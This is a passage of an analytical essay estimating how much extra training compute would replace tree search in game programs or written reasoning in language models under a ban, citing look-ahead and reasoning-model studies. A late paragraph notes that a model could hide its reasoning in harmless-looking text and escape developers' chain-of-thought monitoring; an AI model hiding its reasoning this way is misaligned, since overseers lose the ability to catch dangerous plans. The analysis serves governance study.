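A player makes at most 41 moves in a game on this board, so that is at least 9.5 million games. Even Jones's rating tournament, which had about 700 million games between 2,800 saved players, gave each player only about 500,000 games, too few for the compute saved by not searching to make up for the extra training compute.

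For AlphaGo Zero the break-even point is much further away. If its 29 million self-play games averaged 200 moves, with 1,600 simulations per move, training took about 9 trillion evaluations. Even with only the 18,000-fold increase in training compute, a version without search would have to play 8 to 17 trillion moves before it used less compute overall.

Passing the break-even point doesn't make a ban free, because a player with a little search may be cheaper still. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the best split. Increasing training by 1% costs 1% of the training bill and, at an exchange rate of r, saves about r% of the bill for playing. Total compute is lowest when these are equal, which means that training should cost r times as much as all the play. At the Hex rate, 54% of the total should go to training. Over a billion moves, three players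 of equal strength would then cost:

| Nodes per move | Training (FLOP) | Play (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.05 × 10^16 | 25.6 × 10^16 | 25.7 × 10^16 |
| 16 | 0.95 × 10^16 | 0.8 × 10^16 | 1.75 × 10^16 |
| 1 | 10 × 10^16 | 0.05 × 10^16 | 10.05 × 10^16 |

The player without search uses less compute than the one that searches 512 nodes, but almost six times as much as the one that searches 16. It uses the least compute of any player only after about 170 billion moves, when its evaluations, one per move, have used almost as much compute as its training.

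### Where no amount of training is enough

These prices rise without limit if the gains from training shrink towards zero. In the earlier example of two S-curves, successive tenfold increases in training added 400, 200 and 100 Elo. If each further step adds half as much as the last, the total approaches 800 but never reaches it:

| Elo that search adds | Training needed to replace it |
|---|---|
| 600 | 100 times |
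| 700 | 1,000 times |
| 750 | 10,000 times |
| 790 | 2 million times |
| 800 | No amount is enough |

Epoch AI's fit for Hex has the same shape, with a limit of −500 Elo for training alone. The training compute needed to replace search becomes extreme before that limit. Epoch AI counts a trade as useful only while the marginal rate is better than six orders of magnitude of training compute for one of search, so beyond that range a tenfold cut in search takes at least a million times the training compute.

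Gains from training in Go could also level off long before perfect play. During KataGo's 2019–20 run, the gain from each tenfold increase in training fell from 1,250 Elo to 680, shrinking by about a third per step. If that decline had continued, the next tenfold increase would have added about 480 Elo, the one after it 310, and all later ones together about 570. That total of roughly 1,400 Elo is less than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-Elo gap between playing with and without search, so no amount of training would close the gap. The same records are also consistent with the gain holding at 680 Elo per tenfold increase, in which case about 1,400 times the training would be enough. KataGo has since improved with new networks and training methods, so its early slowdown was not a permanent limit.

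### Search during training

All these training compute figures are for a ban that applies only when the program plays. Training could still use as much search as before, and for a program like AlphaGo Zero, nearly all the extra training compute would go to search. The raw network can choose a good move immediately only because search examined similar positions during training.

The chess transformers that learned from Stockfish depend on search too. Labelling their training moves took Stockfish about 24 years of processor time. The transformers don't search during a game (apart from the checks in won positions), but they would have learned far less if the ban on search had also applied to Stockfish.

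Whether this matters depends on the reason for the ban. If the worry is that a system will work out new plans in situations its developers never tested, a network that only repeats the results of old searches may be acceptable. But if the worry is that search produces harmful strategies at all, training can still copy them into the network. Banning search during training as well would require much more compute to make up for it. The measured rates can't be used to estimate how much more, because they come almost entirely from networks that learned from a search.

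### Look-ahead inside the network

Banning tree search also can't guarantee that a network doesn't look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela transformer that chose its moves with a single evaluation. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them.

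For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board on which the right move no longer worked. They ran the network on both boards and copied its internal values for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network then became less confident in the right move, it had been using information stored at that square. The square where the player's following move would land, two plies later, had an unusually large effect. In one of the later layers, replacing its values would typically lower a 50% probability for the right move to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, no other square would typically lower it below 37%.

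Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first, through one number out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. A simple classifier could also predict the player's following move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

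This is evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which would be closer to search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. In 609 puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing the squares used by one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh ply, though the traces at the seventh were faint.

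Neither study identified an internal objective by which the network scores its options, so they do not establish that it is a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. But they show that a network can learn look-ahead even with built-in search. Leela normally plays with a tree search, and the network learned to predict the choices of such a search, which is easier for a network that can calculate a few moves itself. A network trained without any built-in search might have learned more look-ahead or less, but nobody has compared the two.

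Internal look-ahead is less reliable than a real search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the same Leela network preferred after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer preferred the right move but the final output did not, often because the last layers replaced a sacrifice with a quieter move. In 97% of these cases, the network rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose. Comparing the two positions would take only two more evaluations and could correct most of these mistakes, but a strict ban on search would rule it out.

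### Written reasoning in language models

In language models, the closest equivalent of search is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token (a word or part of one) takes one pass through the network, and later passes can build on the tokens already written. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimization to be easier when a system can store and reuse intermediate results, so their worry applies here too.

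Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated how much of this reasoning it takes to replace training. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but does not represent its official view. According to the post, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as many tokens at inference, or 1.4 tenfold steps, to perform as well. The token counts behind this figure give a smaller ratio. On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. The ratio between these counts is about 14, or 1.16 tenfold steps.

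Fourteen is very close to Jones's fifteen, but the Hex rate is in arithmetic operations (FLOP) and this one is in tokens. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the compute for one pass through a language model grows as the square root of its training compute. Subtracting that exponent of 0.5 from rates of 1.16 and 1.4 gives about 0.7 to 0.9 in FLOP, which is nearer to the rate for strong Hex players.

Epoch AI's own ranges for language models depend on the kind of task:

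| Kind of task | Extra inference (tenfold steps) | Training saved (tenfold steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 | About 1 |
| Tasks with several reasoning steps or easier parts | 2–3 | About 2 |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check, such as code | 5–6 | 3–4 |

Reversing the trade-offs in the table suggests that removing deliberation could require ten times as much training compute on an ordinary task and up to 10,000 times as much on a programming problem. These figures are a doubtful guide to the effect of a ban, because the largest range comes from generating many answers and testing them, not from longer reasoning, and Epoch AI had too little data on chain of thought to fit a curve. Epoch AI also estimates that 10 to 100 times as much training compute would allow a tenfold cut in inference compute, but this relies on making the model smaller.

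Forethought gives an exchange rate between 1 and 2 for AI in general, but this doesn't independently support the Hex rate because it is based on Jones's results and on Epoch AI's study, which includes Hex. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the same range and notes that the gains from extra inference often level off after a few tenfold increases.

### Models with reasoning switched off

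Comparing the same model with and without reasoning comes closest to measuring the effect of a ban. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that an ordinary model would need around ten times as much pre-training (the initial training on text) to match early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly half of this advantage, on a logarithmic scale, remained when extended thinking was switched off. That half came from reasoning training, and the model keeps it much as a raw Go network keeps what it learned from search. The other half was equivalent to about three times (√10) as much pre-training, and extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens to get it. By this estimate, replacing reasoning would take less additional training than replacing search does in Hex. But the estimates for individual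 tests ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain, and they rest on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its predecessor with reasoning training added.

A ban would also affect tasks and models very unevenly. Reasoning brought essentially no benefit on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained at least as much as the larger on a test of conversations with tool use. Where the better-trained model gains more, the effects of training and reasoning don't simply add up as they do in Epoch AI's formula for Hex, and a ban takes more away from stronger models.

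A more recent measurement suggests that the gap is growing. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. OpenAI's older o3-mini needed about 1,500 reasoning tokens for questions of that difficulty, so the newer model can immediately answer some questions that the older one had to reason through in writing.

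The length of task that models can handle without written reasoning doubles about every 373 days, although the doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days for models that reason in writing. If both trends continue, the ratio of task length with reasoning to task length without it will double about once a year. Without reasoning, task length would take seven and a half years to grow from three minutes to an eight-hour working day. The two trends come from different tasks, and both reflect better methods as well as more compute, so they don't show how much training compute would replace written reasoning.

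### Carrying board-game rates over to language models

The best argument for using the board-game rates is that the mechanism is similar. In both cases, the system uses extra computation on the problem at hand, and training can then teach the network to reproduce some of the results without it. The equal-strength curves also have similar shapes. Ruiloba Portilla found that gains from more tokens level off and that models with more training score higher at any token budget, so the best results need both.

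But a game program knows the rules exactly and can follow any line of play to a definite result, whereas a language model often has to judge its own intermediate steps and may judge them wrongly. Its tasks are also far more varied than the positions of one game. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, variety makes training a poorer substitute for work done at run time, so the board-game rates may understate how much extra training a ban would require. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* that language models show signs of planning before they write anything, yet written reasoning remains critical for tasks with several steps.

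A ban on written reasoning is also harder to define. A game program without search makes one evaluation and plays, while a language model makes a new pass for every word of its answer. Under a ban, the model could still work through a problem in the answer itself, or learn to hide its reasoning in text that looks harmless. Ward and colleagues point out that developers read written reasoning to catch dangerous plans. Forbidding it would remove that check and reward models for reasoning where nobody can read it, just as removing AlphaGo's tree search might encourage a hidden one.

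Finally, even when a formula gives a finite amount of training compute that would replace reasoning, language-model developers may be unable to use that much. A game program can generate as many new games as its developers have compute for. Language models learn mainly from human text, and Epoch AI warns that there isn't enough of it for pre-training runs many orders of magnitude larger than today's. Text written by models could make up the shortage, but the best of it often comes from long reasoning, which developers would still have to allow during training. Regulation could also limit training compute. MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a developer already at that limit could not make up for lost reasoning with a larger run.
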